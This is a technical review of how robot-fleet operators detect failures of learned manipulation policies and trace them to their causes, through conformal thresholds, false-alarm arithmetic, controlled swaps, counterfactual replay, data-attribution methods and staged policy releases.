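Sampling many plans takes time that a moving robot may not have. STAC, the consistency test from *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, compares batches of 256 sampled plans. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) measured 1.45 seconds per step for STAC and about 0.04 seconds for their own detector, which estimates how likely an observation is. Comparing single plans is much faster. Seligmann and colleagues' whole detector added 3 milliseconds to the 136 milliseconds that one of their policies took.

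Disagreement among separately trained networks is an older signal of the same kind. The developer must train several networks and the robot must run them all, which takes a lot of computation when the models are large.

### Failure features, progress and a second model

The policy's internal values may also contain direct signs of failure. In *SAFE*, Gu, Ju and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to tell failed episodes from successful ones using values from the policy's last layer. In one set of simulated tasks, the values from failed episodes clustered in the same region regardless of the task, which suggested that one detector could work for many tasks. On a real robot, the values from failed and successful episodes were less clearly separated. The method needs recorded failures, and may miss kinds of failure that the recordings don't include.

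Lack of progress is another sign of failure, and it is useful for detecting robots that freeze or keep retrying. *Progress Probes P²* describes a linear probe that estimates task progress from the policy's activations and is trained without recorded failures. However, such a probe might register normal progress if a robot carries an empty gripper to the plate and its activations follow their usual sequence.

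Finally, a separate vision-language model can judge from recent images and a task description whether the robot is failing. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) includes such a monitor, which receives one image per second and returns yes or no. A separate model doesn't necessarily share the policy's shortcuts, but Römer and colleagues point out that these models are slow and recognise an error only once it is visible.

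| Signal | Confusion it tends to catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from training data | Unfamiliar scenes, endless retries | Errors in familiar-looking scenes |
| Disagreement among actions | Wavering, jerky movement | Smooth movement towards the wrong object |
| Failure features in the policy | Failures like those in the recordings | New kinds of failure |
| Lack of progress | Freezing, endless retries | Steady progress on the wrong task |
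| Separate vision-language model | Wrong object, ignored instruction | Brief or subtle errors |

The hardest failures to detect are confident errors, in which the robot smoothly does the wrong thing in a scene that resembles its training data. When π0 was told to move the snack bag and neatly moved the tissue bag instead, its plans may well have been consistent with one another throughout. Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores an instruction, and they suggest adding a vision-language model for such cases.

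The policy's own confidence does little to help detect failures. Gu and colleagues tested four measures based on the probabilities that OpenVLA assigned to its actions. They reported the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and the four measures ranged from 0.44 to 0.54.

### Setting the threshold

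Most of these detectors set their thresholds with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses successful episodes to limit false alarms. The following example uses 99 successful episodes and a false-alarm target of 5 per cent.

1. Run the detector on the 99 episodes, none of which took part in training it.
2. Record the highest score in each episode.
3. Sort the 99 highest scores from smallest to largest.
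4. Use the 95th smallest as the threshold.

If nothing distinguishes a new successful episode from the other 99, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so it has a 5 per cent chance of doing so. For n episodes and a target probability α, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

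The surgical study used 19 episodes and the same target, so its threshold was the largest of the 19 scores. Both sets give a 5 per cent false-alarm rate on average, but a threshold based on a smaller set is less reliable. If the episodes are independent, about one in seven thresholds based on 19 episodes will have a true false-alarm rate above 10 per cent, compared with about one in 40 based on 99 episodes.

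Very small calibration sets can't support a strict false-alarm target. With ten episodes, the new score has a 1/11 chance of being the highest, so the lowest false-alarm rate that the method can guarantee is about 9 per cent. Römer and colleagues had ten calibration episodes for each real-robot task and averaged their results over targets from 1 to 10 per cent, most of which are too strict for ten episodes.

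A common shortcut omits the "+ 1". With ten episodes and a target of 10 per cent, the shortcut selects the ninth score instead of the tenth, which raises the false-alarm probability to 2/11, or 18 per cent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes a detector with an uncorrected threshold and therefore treats the stated level as approximate.

Scores often start low and rise during an episode, so a single threshold may miss early signs of failure. Xu and colleagues use a threshold that changes with time, equal to the average score of successful episodes at each moment plus a margin. This assumes that episodes proceed at a similar pace. Seligmann and colleagues kept a constant threshold because their episodes varied greatly in length.

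Conformal prediction limits false alarms but promises nothing about detection. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy the guarantee perfectly.

### New policies and new sites

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, the assumption that the calibration scores and the new score are equally likely in any order. A policy update breaks this assumption because the calibration scores come from the old policy, and the update changes the robot's movements and internal values.

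The phone-packing server sent out a new policy every 500 training steps, and each version would need its own calibration. A single robot would take about four hours to complete 99 successful packing episodes. A fleet of 96 could do it in a few minutes, but the false-alarm guarantee would then apply only to the fleet as a whole. If nine tenths of the robots had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent and the rest had a rate of 41 per cent, the average would still be 5 per cent.

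A new site also breaks the assumption, because its lighting, objects and layout can shift the scores. Xu and colleagues tested this with a two-armed robot that folded towels and wiped up spills. They calibrated the detectors under familiar conditions, then either crumpled the towel and placed a blue spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green towel after training it with white and grey ones. Most detectors did worse, and some raised an alarm in nearly every successful episode.

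Some of those alarms may have been justified. Successful episodes under the new conditions were often slow and jerky, and Xu and colleagues suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. Recalibrating with successful episodes from the new setting helped, but a robot has none when it first arrives at a site, so the threshold is least reliable then.

New tasks cause the same difficulty. Gu and colleagues calibrated on some tasks and tested on others, and false alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks.

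### Results in simulation and on real robots

The table shows results at fixed thresholds. The first three rows come from the same five tasks, two of them on real robots, and differ only in how Römer and colleagues set the threshold. The last two rows come from *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026), which monitors π0.5.

| Test | Failures detected | Successful episodes with an alarm | Time of alarm |
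|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER, constant threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% of the way through |
| FIPER, average plus a margin | 72% | 16% | 47% of the way through |
| FIPER, separate threshold for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% of the way through |
| Internal features, four simulated tasks | 99% | 3% | 10 steps after the failure began |
| Internal features, real stove task | 8 of 11 | One episode | 2 seconds before the operator intervened |

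The third row is Römer and colleagues' main result, but the mathematical guarantee does not cover its threshold. The two thresholds it does cover produced far fewer false alarms but missed many more failures. Their false-alarm rates were still above the targets, probably because some successful test episodes took place under altered conditions. The researchers also chose the type of threshold based on its results on these same tasks, so the figures may be better than they would be on new tasks.

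FIPER raises an alarm only if the observations are unfamiliar and the actions are uncertain. When Römer and colleagues let either condition trigger an alarm, with a separate threshold for each moment, the detector caught every failure but also raised an alarm in 95 per cent of successful episodes. Seligmann and colleagues also use an "either" rule, but with constant thresholds. They tested it on six real tasks, including stacking, opening drawers and kitchen work, with about 80 episodes for each policy. Distance and disagreement each did well on some tasks and poorly on others, but combining them gave more consistent results.

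Performance depended heavily on the policy as well as the detector. Seligmann and colleagues report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises what share of alarms are real as the detector catches more failures. The area ranged from 0.86 to 1.00 with the policy X-VLA, but from 0.63 to 0.96 with π0.5. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because this measure tends to fall when a policy fails less often.

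Ahmed and colleagues convert the policy's activations into a longer list of features, most of which are zero at any moment. They keep the features that reliably accompany a recognisable event, such as the gripper closing. The detector tracks how long each feature stays on and how often it switches, and learns which patterns precede failure. In simulation, a version that used the unprocessed activations caught 95 per cent of failures with 6 per cent false alarms, and the detector that used the features did better.

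On a real arm, the main versions of both detectors were hardly better than chance. The table gives the best version chosen before the experiment, on a task where the robot put a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot. Based on 11 failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that version's detection rate is about 39 to 94 per cent. In a cup-stacking task, the same approach detected every failure with the second cup but none with the first.

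Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak results to short recordings. The operator stopped a failing robot after about two seconds, so only 9 to 14 per cent of the frames in a failed attempt showed the failure, compared with about 65 per cent for OpenVLA in simulation. The explanation is plausible, but a deployed detector would also have to detect a failure within the first seconds to be useful.

Other results on real robots are also modest. Gu and colleagues recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks with a Franka arm. On tasks left out of the detector's training, no method had an AUROC above 0.64, whereas their own detectors averaged 0.77 and 0.78 on unseen tasks in simulation. Xu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successful episodes without an alarm) of about 74 per cent on hardware. That figure uses the best of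 several scores in each setting, so a team that had to choose one score beforehand would probably do worse.

Studies also choose different false-alarm targets, which makes their detection rates hard to compare. *Foresight* (2026), which presents a detector for long tasks, uses a target of 2 per cent on two simulated benchmarks, 20 per cent on a third and 10 per cent on real robots.

### How early an alarm comes

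An alarm 30 per cent of the way through an episode may come before or after the damage. In a 60-second episode, the alarm would come at 18 seconds, which gives a supervisor 12 seconds to intervene if the robot is going to drop a cup at 30 seconds, but is six seconds late if the robot drops it at 12 seconds.

Measuring detection delay requires deciding when each failure began. In *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers inspected recordings frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task. That moment is easy to identify when a robot drops a cup, but much harder when it freezes and might recover. Seligmann and colleagues consider the choice fundamentally arbitrary when a policy can retry, so they measure time from the start of the episode and count a missed failure as detected at its end.

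Episode length can distort the results too. Simulators often end an episode as soon as the robot succeeds but let a failed one run to a time limit, so a detector that measured only elapsed time would eventually identify every failure. Gu and colleagues therefore cut the LIBERO episodes for each task to the same length before comparing scores. Ahmed and colleagues tested a clock that raised an alarm once an attempt had lasted longer than 95 per cent of successful ones. The clock raised the alarm 49 to 158 steps after a failure began, compared with 10 to 28 steps for their detector.

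### False alarms in a fleet

Even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a fleet completes 5,000 episodes and 100 of them, or 2 per cent, fail. A detector that catches 80 per cent of failures raises 80 correct alarms. If its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent, it also raises 245 false alarms among the 4,900 successful episodes. Only about one in four of the 325 alarms is real.

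The next table repeats this calculation for other cases. The last two rows use detection and false-alarm rates from FIPER's main result and from Ahmed and colleagues' simulation, on the assumption that these rates would hold in the fleet.

| Episodes that fail | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 5% | 80 | 245 | 25% |
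| 0.5% | 80% | 5% | 20 | 249 | 7% |
| 30% | 80% | 5% | 1,200 | 175 | 87% |
| 2% | 91% | 35% | 91 | 1,715 | 5% |
| 2% | 99% | 3% | 99 | 147 | 40% |

The third row resembles many laboratory tests, in which researchers deliberately make failures common. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, moved and rotated objects until 30 per cent of π0.5's simulated attempts failed. This was reasonable because a test with three failures would show very little, but the same detector looks much worse in a fleet whose robots usually succeed.

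The second row shows that improving the policy makes each alarm less likely to be real. If supervisors learn that 93 per cent of alarms are false, they may start to ignore them, just when the remaining failures are the unusual ones. In the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.6 per cent for half the alarms to be real. Guaranteeing that rate with conformal prediction takes at least 61 successful episodes per calibration.

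### Sharing a few supervisors among many robots

If a supervisor spends two minutes on each alarm in the original example, the 325 alarms take nearly 11 hours, including more than eight hours on robots that would have succeeded anyway. Alarms may also arrive together, as Waymo's requests for confirmation did during the San Francisco power cut, so an operator has to decide which robot to help first.

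*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives each robot a priority, based on signs such as uncertainty or the risk of failure, and assigns the available people to the robots with the highest priorities. The people's corrections become training data for the robots' shared policy. The researchers compared methods by how much reward the fleet earned per unit of human effort. In simulations with 100 robots, the choice of which robots to help had a large effect on this measure. The researchers also ran a physical test in which two remote supervisors helped four robot arms push blocks.

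Ranking robots by score avoids some of the problems of setting a threshold, because an available supervisor can always help the robot with the highest score. But the scores must be comparable across tasks. A score of 4 might be normal for a robot that brews tea but alarming for one that packs shoes. One solution is to replace each score with its percentile among successful episodes of the same task. A tea robot that scores higher than 98 per cent of successful tea episodes would then get help before a shoe robot that scores higher than 60 per cent of successful shoe episodes.

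A robot that makes a confident error has a low score and goes to the back of the queue for help. Supervisors don't correct it, so the shared policy gets no new data to help it unlearn the mistake. Supervisors could counter this by spending some of their time on randomly chosen robots.

Later fleet systems estimate uncertainty differently. *IIFL* (Datta, Hoque and colleagues, 2023) allows for supervisors who demonstrate the same task in different ways, which could register as uncertainty on a simpler measure. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that predicts future internal values, and measures how far an observation lies from familiar ones. Römer and colleagues adapted only the distance measure, and in their tests it raised a false alarm in 76 per cent of successful episodes. That result doesn't apply to the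 complete system, which also learns from recorded failures, but a queue based on the distance measure alone would waste a lot of supervisors' time.

### Comparing robots with their peers

The detectors described so far compare a robot with stored data. In a fleet, a detector can also compare a robot's behaviour with that of the other robots. This approach comes largely from research on swarms, which are large groups of robots without central control. In *Generic, Scalable and Decentralized Fault Detection for Robot Swarms* (2017), Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis describe simulated robots that observe and classify one another's behaviour. An algorithm modelled on the immune system learns during operation which behaviour is normal, so engineers don't have to define it beforehand.

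A simple version could compare how long robots take to cross a warehouse aisle. Suppose nine robots take about 40 seconds and a tenth takes 95. A rule that flags any time above one and a half times the median would flag the slow robot. If the floor is wet and all ten take 90 seconds, the median rises too and the rule flags none of them, whereas a fixed limit of 60 seconds would raise ten unnecessary alarms.

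The same adjustment hides an error that all the robots share. If a faulty update makes all ten take 95 seconds, none of them stands out. The seven Waymo cars that drove between the same cones would have looked normal beside one another. Operators can leave part of the fleet on the previous version of the software and compare the two groups. Fixed limits also help, because they do not change with the fleet's behaviour.

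Peer comparison can also flag a useful new behaviour as a fault. In the two-room simulation by Altmann and colleagues, the repaired agent took a short detour that prevented a jam in the doorway. In a larger group, a robot that had learned such a detour would stand out from peers that drove straight into the jam. If a supervisor corrected the detour, the robot would lose the better behaviour, and the correction would become training data.

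The comparison makes sense only between robots in similar situations. Among the 96 packing robots, it would have identified the ones that kept failing, but not whether the robots or their work areas caused the failures.

### Evidence from use

Gu, Xu, Römer, Seligmann, Ahmed and their colleagues ran their tests in simulation or in laboratories, with one robot station at a time. The tests show that useful warning signals exist, but not that a detector would reduce failures in a working fleet, and they provide no evidence about emergent failures. A progress signal would probably catch two robots stuck at a doorway, but a distance score might miss them if each robot's view of the doorway was familiar.

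Many of the measurements come from recordings. The surgical study, for example, tested detection on recorded episodes and replayed them as a live stream to measure delay. In a replay, an alarm has no effect on the robot. In real use, stopping a robot while it holds a full cup creates a new situation that may itself be unfamiliar. Stopping the robot also removes evidence about whether the alarm was right, because nobody can observe what the robot would have done if it had continued. An operator could recover some of this evidence by letting the robot continue after an alarm in a random sample of cases where a failure would be harmless.

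Deployed fleets use related mechanisms. Waymo's cars send requests for remote help, and supervisors of the packing robots ended attempts that made no progress. Neither the recall reports nor the packing study gives both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for an automatic detector.

To measure a detection rate in service, reviewers must search the episodes without an alarm for missed failures. In the example of 5,000 episodes, 4,675 had no alarm, and these included 20 failures. A reviewer who checked 500 of them at random would expect to find about two failures, so even a careful audit of that size would give only a rough estimate of how many the detector misses.

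## How developers trace a failure to its cause

A failure detector can warn that a gripper has stopped making progress, but the warning is the same whether the cause is a worn motor, a late message or a bad set of training recordings. To find the cause, developers have to change something and see whether the failure changes with it. The work has a natural order:

1. Preserve the logs from every robot involved, on a common clock, with the exact policy version each one ran.
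2. Reproduce the event, on a robot or in simulation.
3. Isolate the component that produced the wrong movement, such as a motor, a network link, the policy or the code around it.
4. Identify what made that component fail.
5. Repair it, and test the repair on related cases as well as the original one.

An engineer who restarts the robot and installs a new policy before investigating may end the failure but destroy the evidence needed to explain it.

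### What to log when several robots are involved

To explain what one robot did on its own, developers need a record of its observations, commands, joint readings, software faults and policy version. If other robots were involved, they also need to know what those robots did, when each message left and arrived, and which policy version each robot was running.

Suppose robot B hands a part to robot A, and A waits for B's message before closing its gripper. B sends the message at 10.0 seconds and A receives it at 10.8. In A's log, the gripper stays open too long, which makes A's policy look slow to act. Developers can see that the message was slow by comparing the two logs, but only if the robots' clocks agree. If A's clock is a second behind B's, A's log records the arrival at 9.8 seconds, before B sent the message.

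Many robots run on ROS 2, a framework that lets programs on one or more computers exchange messages. *ros2_tracing* (Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais, 2022) presents tools that record these exchanges, and reports that full recording delayed messages by only 0.0033 milliseconds on average. *Message Flow Analysis with Complex Causal Links for Distributed ROS 2 Systems* (Bédard, Lajoie and colleagues, 2022) extends the tools to follow messages between computers and link each output to the inputs that led to it. Developers must synchronise traces from different computers before analysing them together (*Analyze, Debug, Optimize*, 2022). Such a trace can show that a command was late or was meant for a crashed process, but not whether the policy chose a sensible movement.

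A simulated experiment shows the danger of consulting only one robot's sensors. In *Which Hand Was Late?*, Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026) had one robot arm turn a key while another pushed a door. The door opened only if the push was strong enough while the key was turned. They trained simple classifiers, each using one kind of sensor, to distinguish attempts in which an arm was late from attempts in which the push was too weak. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

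When the key arm was late, its wrist sensor scored 1.00, but the pushing arm's force sensor scored only 0.40. Developers who based their diagnosis on the pushing arm would blame a weak push, and the obvious fix would be to make that arm push harder. Joint readings from both arms scored 1.00 when the key arm was late and 0.97 when the pushing arm was late.

These results depended on the arms starting on a regular schedule. When they started at random times, the joint readings scored 0.65 at best, although the gap between the two starting times still separated the cases almost perfectly. Logs should therefore record when each robot began its action, so that developers don't have to infer it later.

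### Swapping one thing at a time

In an invented example, robots at two sites lift parts out of trays, and all of them run one shared policy. On a Monday, the operator replaces version 12 of the policy with version 13. From the next day, robot 7, which works beside two others at site A, stops above the tray with its gripper open in 30 per cent of attempts. It hardly ever did this before the update.

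The timing of the failure suggests that the update caused it, but a gripper could have worn out at the same time. The engineers therefore change one thing at a time and keep everything else the same. The table lists the result to expect from each possible cause.

| Change | Worn gripper | Distribution shift at site A | Bad pooled data | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another robot takes robot 7's place | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues |
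| Robot 7 works beside two others at site B | Continues | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| All the robots return to version 12 | Continues | Either | Stops | Either |
| Robot 7 works alone at site A | Continues | Continues | Continues | Stops |

"Either" appears where the answer depends on the old policy. Version 12 may cope with conditions that version 13 can't handle, and robots running version 12 may keep out of one another's way.

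After a swap, developers need to run enough trials to tell whether it had an effect. If it had none and the robot still hesitates 30 per cent of the time, five trials in a row will pass without a hesitation about 17 per cent of the time, but 20 will do so less than once in a thousand. For a fault that still appears in 5 per cent of attempts, it takes 59 trials to bring the chance of seeing no faults below 5 per cent.

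Suppose the engineers run 20 trials after each change. The replacement robot hesitates in seven trials, and robot 7 hesitates in six when working alone. Robot 7 never hesitates at site B, or at site A with version 12. The first two results rule out the gripper and make the neighbours an unlikely cause. Together, the results fit a distribution shift at site A that version 12 could handle, but they don't explain why version 13 can't.

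The update included a new network and new camera code. When the engineers run the new network with the old camera code, the hesitation remains, so the fault is in the network. They then look for differences between the sites. Site A uses blue trays and site B uses grey ones, and robot 7 stops hesitating at site A as soon as it gets a grey tray.

Developers who test one change at a time can miss the causes of a failure that has two. In 119 of Bonin and colleagues' simulated attempts, the arms acted at different times and the push was also too weak for the lock. When the researchers replayed these attempts, the door opened in three when they corrected only the timing, in none when they only made the lock easier to open, and in all 119 when they did both. Developers who tried only single changes would probably have dismissed both causes.

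In Bonin and colleagues' tests, repairs based on a diagnosis of one cause fixed 211 of 386 failed attempts within two tries. A method that tried one correction and then, if necessary, both together fixed 297, as many as a method that was given the true cause. So when no single swap explains a fault, it makes sense to test pairs of swaps before declaring the fault random.

### Replay with one factor changed

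Real events happen once, so nobody can observe what would have followed from a different action. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) addresses this with the driving simulator CARLA. The researchers run the same simulated world three times: with the original action, with a different action, and with the different action but an event removed, such as a waiting car pulling out of a side street. Any difference between two runs must come from what the researchers changed.

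The simplest kind of replay needs no simulator. In the invented case, the engineers take saved images from robot 7, recolour the tray from blue to grey and run them through version 13. The policy keeps the gripper open when the tray is blue and closes it when the tray is grey. This test shows what the policy does at one moment but not what would have happened next.

To trace the failure, engineers need a simulator, and they have to decide how the other robots in it behave. In a non-reactive simulation, as *DriveMLP* (2026) defines it, the others follow their recorded paths whatever the tested vehicle does. *DriveMLP* trains this way because the expert's recorded path is a fair standard only while the others move as they did in the recording.

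Replaying a recorded failure can give false results when the other robots only repeat their recorded movements. Suppose robot B slowed down at a crossing because robot A cut in front of it. An engineer replays the event but makes A wait. The recorded B still slows down, so the engineer could wrongly conclude that both robots would have hesitated at an empty crossing, when a real B would have driven on. If the engineer makes A stay in the crossing longer, the recorded B drives straight into it.

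*ReactSim-Bench* (2026) found many such collisions in simulated traffic when the tested vehicle departed from its recorded path. Learned models of the other drivers reduced these collisions substantially, but the models that best reproduced recorded driving weren't always the best at reacting to something new. *ReactDrive* (2026) generates video of traffic that responds to a changed manoeuvre. Human judges preferred its videos, and the researchers' check flagged fewer frames for possible collisions. Neither measure shows that real drivers would have responded as they do in the videos.

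Because the other robots in a fleet also run programs, engineers can run their policies in the simulator and let them respond, provided the logs record which policy version each robot ran. Errors can still come from simulated cameras, contact forces and random numbers. A sensible first test is to replay the event with nothing changed. If the failure doesn't appear, engineers have little reason to trust the simulator's results for a changed event.

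### From a behaviour to the training data

The engineers now know that version 13 hesitates over blue trays, but not which recordings taught it to. An influence function estimates this without training the policy again. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, z for one training recording, ℓ for the training error on that recording and f for a measure of performance, the influence of z is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ).

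The symbol ∇ stands for the direction and rate at which a quantity changes with the parameters. H describes the curvature of the average training error, which determines how far the parameters move when the data change. I(z) is the rate at which performance would change if training gave recording z slightly more weight. Removing z from a set of n recordings should change performance by about −I(z)/n.

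For example, suppose a policy has a single parameter θ, the length of the pause before a grasp, and training minimises the average of ½(θ − z)², where z is the pause in each recording. If 75 recordings have no pause and 25 have a pause of two seconds, training sets θ to 0.5 seconds. Shorter pauses are better here, so performance is −θ. H is 1 and I(z) = θ − z, which is −1.5 for a recording with a pause. The formula predicts that removing one of these recordings would shorten the policy's pause by 0.015 seconds, and the exact answer is 0.0152.

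The estimate is less accurate for groups of recordings. The predictions for all 25 recordings add up to 0.375 seconds, but removing them all would shorten the pause by the full 0.5 seconds. This matters in a fleet because bad data from one site usually arrives as a group.

*CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) adapts influence functions to robots, whose success depends on a long series of actions. The researchers run the trained policy repeatedly and mark each attempt +1 for success or −1 for failure. They then estimate how much each demonstration contributed to the actions in each attempt. Demonstrations that mostly supported the actions in failed attempts get low scores, and the researchers remove the lowest-scoring ones and train again.

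The researchers tested *CUPID*, which scores demonstrations, on a real robot arm, using 25 attempts per task to compute the scores. In one task, the arm had to move a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle by sliding it or picking it up. Two thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding. When the researchers changed the bin's weight distribution, sliding became unreliable and the policy failed every time. After they removed the lowest-scoring demonstrations, or used the scores to select new ones, success rose to between 84 and 88 per cent.

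In another task, the arm had to pull out a book horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. White backgrounds appeared more often with horizontal pulls in the training data, and the policy had learned to rely on this correlation. When tested against a white background, it often pulled horizontally and made the upper book fall. Filtering raised its success rate from 44 to 84 per cent. A competing method, which looked for situations typical of failed attempts, identified the stacked book as the cause and missed the background.

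These improvements are large, even with only 25 test trials per policy. They show that the scores can be used to choose groups of demonstrations worth removing, but not that the lowest-scoring demonstration caused any particular failure. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that their selection ignores how demonstrations affect one another, and that computing the scores takes about as much compute as training the policy.

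Later work has made the method practical for larger models. *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cut the computation for 50 simulated tasks with π0 from about 8,055 GPU hours to 26. On six real-robot tasks, the policy succeeded in 60 per cent of trials after training on all the data and in 68 per cent after training on the two thirds that the method selected. With 150 trials each, that difference could be due to chance. Training on a random two thirds gave 50 per cent, which is stronger evidence that the scores contain useful information. Other methods still require a lot of computation. *DataMIL* (2025) needs several times as much as a full training run to estimate the effects of data.

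Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Who Taught the Robot That?*, tested attribution more directly. In their simulation, scripted users took turns correcting a delivery robot. The researchers measured each user's true influence by rerunning the whole history without that user, then tried to recover the ranking of six users by influence from the training log. When users took over control, the best method had an average rank correlation of 0.25, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. Counting each user's relevant corrections scored 0.24.

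The log was more useful when one of three users was clearly harmful. Removing each user in turn and repeating the logged training identified the harmful user in 85 to 95 per cent of runs. The researchers note that random noise in the measured influences may have lowered the rank correlations. Even so, developers can expect finding one very bad source to be easier than dividing responsibility among ten ordinary ones.

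### Retraining without one source

In the invented case, the recordings with the most harmful scores come from site B. In the week before the update, site B tried out blue trays, and an operator paused the robot before every grasp to check that the tray was seated. These attempts succeeded, so they entered the experience pool. Site A was closed that week and the pool keeps only recent attempts, so nearly every blue-tray recording in the pool contained a pause.

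The scores make this account plausible. The engineers test it by retraining the policy without that week's recordings from site B. If the new policy no longer hesitates over blue trays, they have direct evidence that the recordings contributed to the hesitation. But testing ten sites this way takes ten training runs, and more if results vary so much between runs that each one needs repeating.

Randomness in training was a serious problem in Pathak and Krishna's simulation. They compared policies by measuring how differently the policies acted in the same situations. Policies trained with and without a given user differed only 1 to 1.75 times as much as two policies trained on the same schedule with different random numbers. A developer who retrained only once could easily have mistaken chance variation for a user's influence.

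The order of training also mattered when researchers tried to remove one user's influence. When users corrected the robot by taking over, repeating the other users' sessions in their original order recovered the policy that would have existed without that user, as closely as random variation allowed, but training on the same data in a single mixed run did not. When users only nudged the robot, no method the researchers tested fully recovered that policy. In one setting, a recorded correction was 70 per cent the robot's own action and 30 per cent the user's choice, so every user's corrections contained habits the robot had learned from other users.

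A fleet has the same problem. If site A's data changed the shared policy, the robots at site B encountered different situations and recorded different data than they otherwise would have. Deleting site A's recordings does not remove that indirect influence from the pooled data.

A data source can also seem unimportant in one comparison and matter in another. *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?* (2026) reports training real robots with and without data from another hardware generation. In a flower-insertion task, the added data raised success from 50 to 78 per cent on the older robots but left it at 10 per cent on the newer ones. The study found no measurable gain when a policy was initially weak and large gains when it was moderately good. Removing a source from a poor policy's training data may therefore reveal little about what that source contributes to a better policy.

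### Explanations from language models

Reviewing failures by hand is slow and needs clear rules. *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026) defines the primary failure as the earliest error that the robot never recovers from and that prevents it from finishing the task. A model suggests candidates, and three people check them against the recorded states. The rule keeps reviewers from blaming the last visible mishap, but the resulting category, such as a failed placement, still describes the error and not its cause. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, about 75 per cent of 180 annotated failures were task-level failures like this, and 25 per cent concerned the model.

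Researchers have tried to automate the whole process of tracing a failure to its cause. *LabRobFail* (2026) tests models on robot failures in chemistry laboratories. Three general-purpose vision-language models classified the failure correctly in 31 to 42 per cent of cases. A model trained for the task reached 73 per cent in laboratories like those in its training data. *RAIDER* (2025), a language-model agent that gathers information with tools before it answers, gave correct explanations in 89 per cent of its tests. In about a quarter of its errors, it had all the information it needed but drew the wrong conclusion.

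Results on real failures can be much worse. Ahmed and colleagues gave a language model a record of the features their detector uses, which come from inside π0.5, and asked it to explain what had happened. On the real stove task, it named the right failure in three of eight cases, while a simple mechanical rule applied to the same record got four right. On the cup-stacking task, it was right about four of ten failures, but it also reported problems in six or seven of eight successful attempts.

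A model's account of a failure can be fluent and specific but still depend on how the question is worded. Bonin and colleagues gave a vision-language model two images from each failed attempt and asked, in three different wordings, whether a particular arm had been late. For the pushing arm, one wording scored 0.97 and another 0.37, which is worse than guessing. A probe recovered the answer almost perfectly from the model's internal values, so the information was present in the model but not reliably reflected in its replies.

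In other cases, the available evidence was not enough to identify the cause. When the key arm was late, nobody could tell from the sensor readings whether the push had also been too weak, because the strength of the lock was hidden. The correct response was to test corrections for both the timing and the push.

Even detecting whether an attempt failed is hard for these models. The best of 13 systems in *FailBench* (2026) had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, and none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on contact between parts.

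An automated explanation is therefore most useful as a hypothesis to test with a swap or a replay. *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) partly follows this approach. Its system asks a vision-language model for the earliest visible failure, the objects involved and the conditions that seem relevant, then rebuilds the scene in simulation and trains the policy on variations of it. On four real tasks, success under unfamiliar conditions reached 90 per cent, compared with about 71 per cent for a similar budget of extra demonstrations. This improvement doesn't prove the diagnoses right, because practice on many variations of a difficult scene could help even when the model named the wrong cause.

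### Releases as experiments

An operator who releases a new policy to the whole fleet at once can compare it only with earlier performance, when the lighting, stock and staff may have been different. In a staged release, some robots receive the new version while the others keep the old one, so the operator can compare the two over the same days. If robots hesitate in 2 per cent of attempts with the old version and 4 per cent with the new one, each group needs about 1,100 attempts for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The operator should choose the groups at random, because otherwise the new version may go first to the best-run site and look better than it is.

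Failures caused by interactions between robots are easy to miss when only a random sample of robots runs the new version. If 10 per cent of the robots run it, only about 1 per cent of encounters between two robots involve two new ones, so a jam that needs two such robots would be about 100 times rarer than after full release. Another 18 per cent of encounters involve one robot of each version, which may cause other problems. Updating all the robots in a few randomly chosen work areas instead tests how robots running the new version interact with each other, though the operator then needs more areas to separate the effect of the version from the effect of the area.

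A silent trial, often called shadow mode, carries less risk. The old policy controls the robot while the new policy receives the same observations and sends its outputs only to a log. In the invented case, version 13 would have kept the gripper open over blue trays while version 12 closed it, and engineers could have found the disagreement before any robot hesitated. However, as in non-reactive replay, each new observation follows from the old policy's action, so engineers can't tell whether version 13 would have paused briefly or permanently. They also can't see how the new policy's small errors would add up or how neighbouring robots would respond to it.

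Rolling the fleet back to an earlier version limits the harm and also tests whether the update caused the hesitation. If the hesitation stops, the update becomes the most likely cause, although something else may have changed that day. The evidence is stronger if the hesitation returns when engineers reinstall version 13 on a few robots in places where a pause is harmless. A rollback usually reverses several changes at once, so the engineers then have to restore the network, the camera code and the settings separately to find which one caused the problem.

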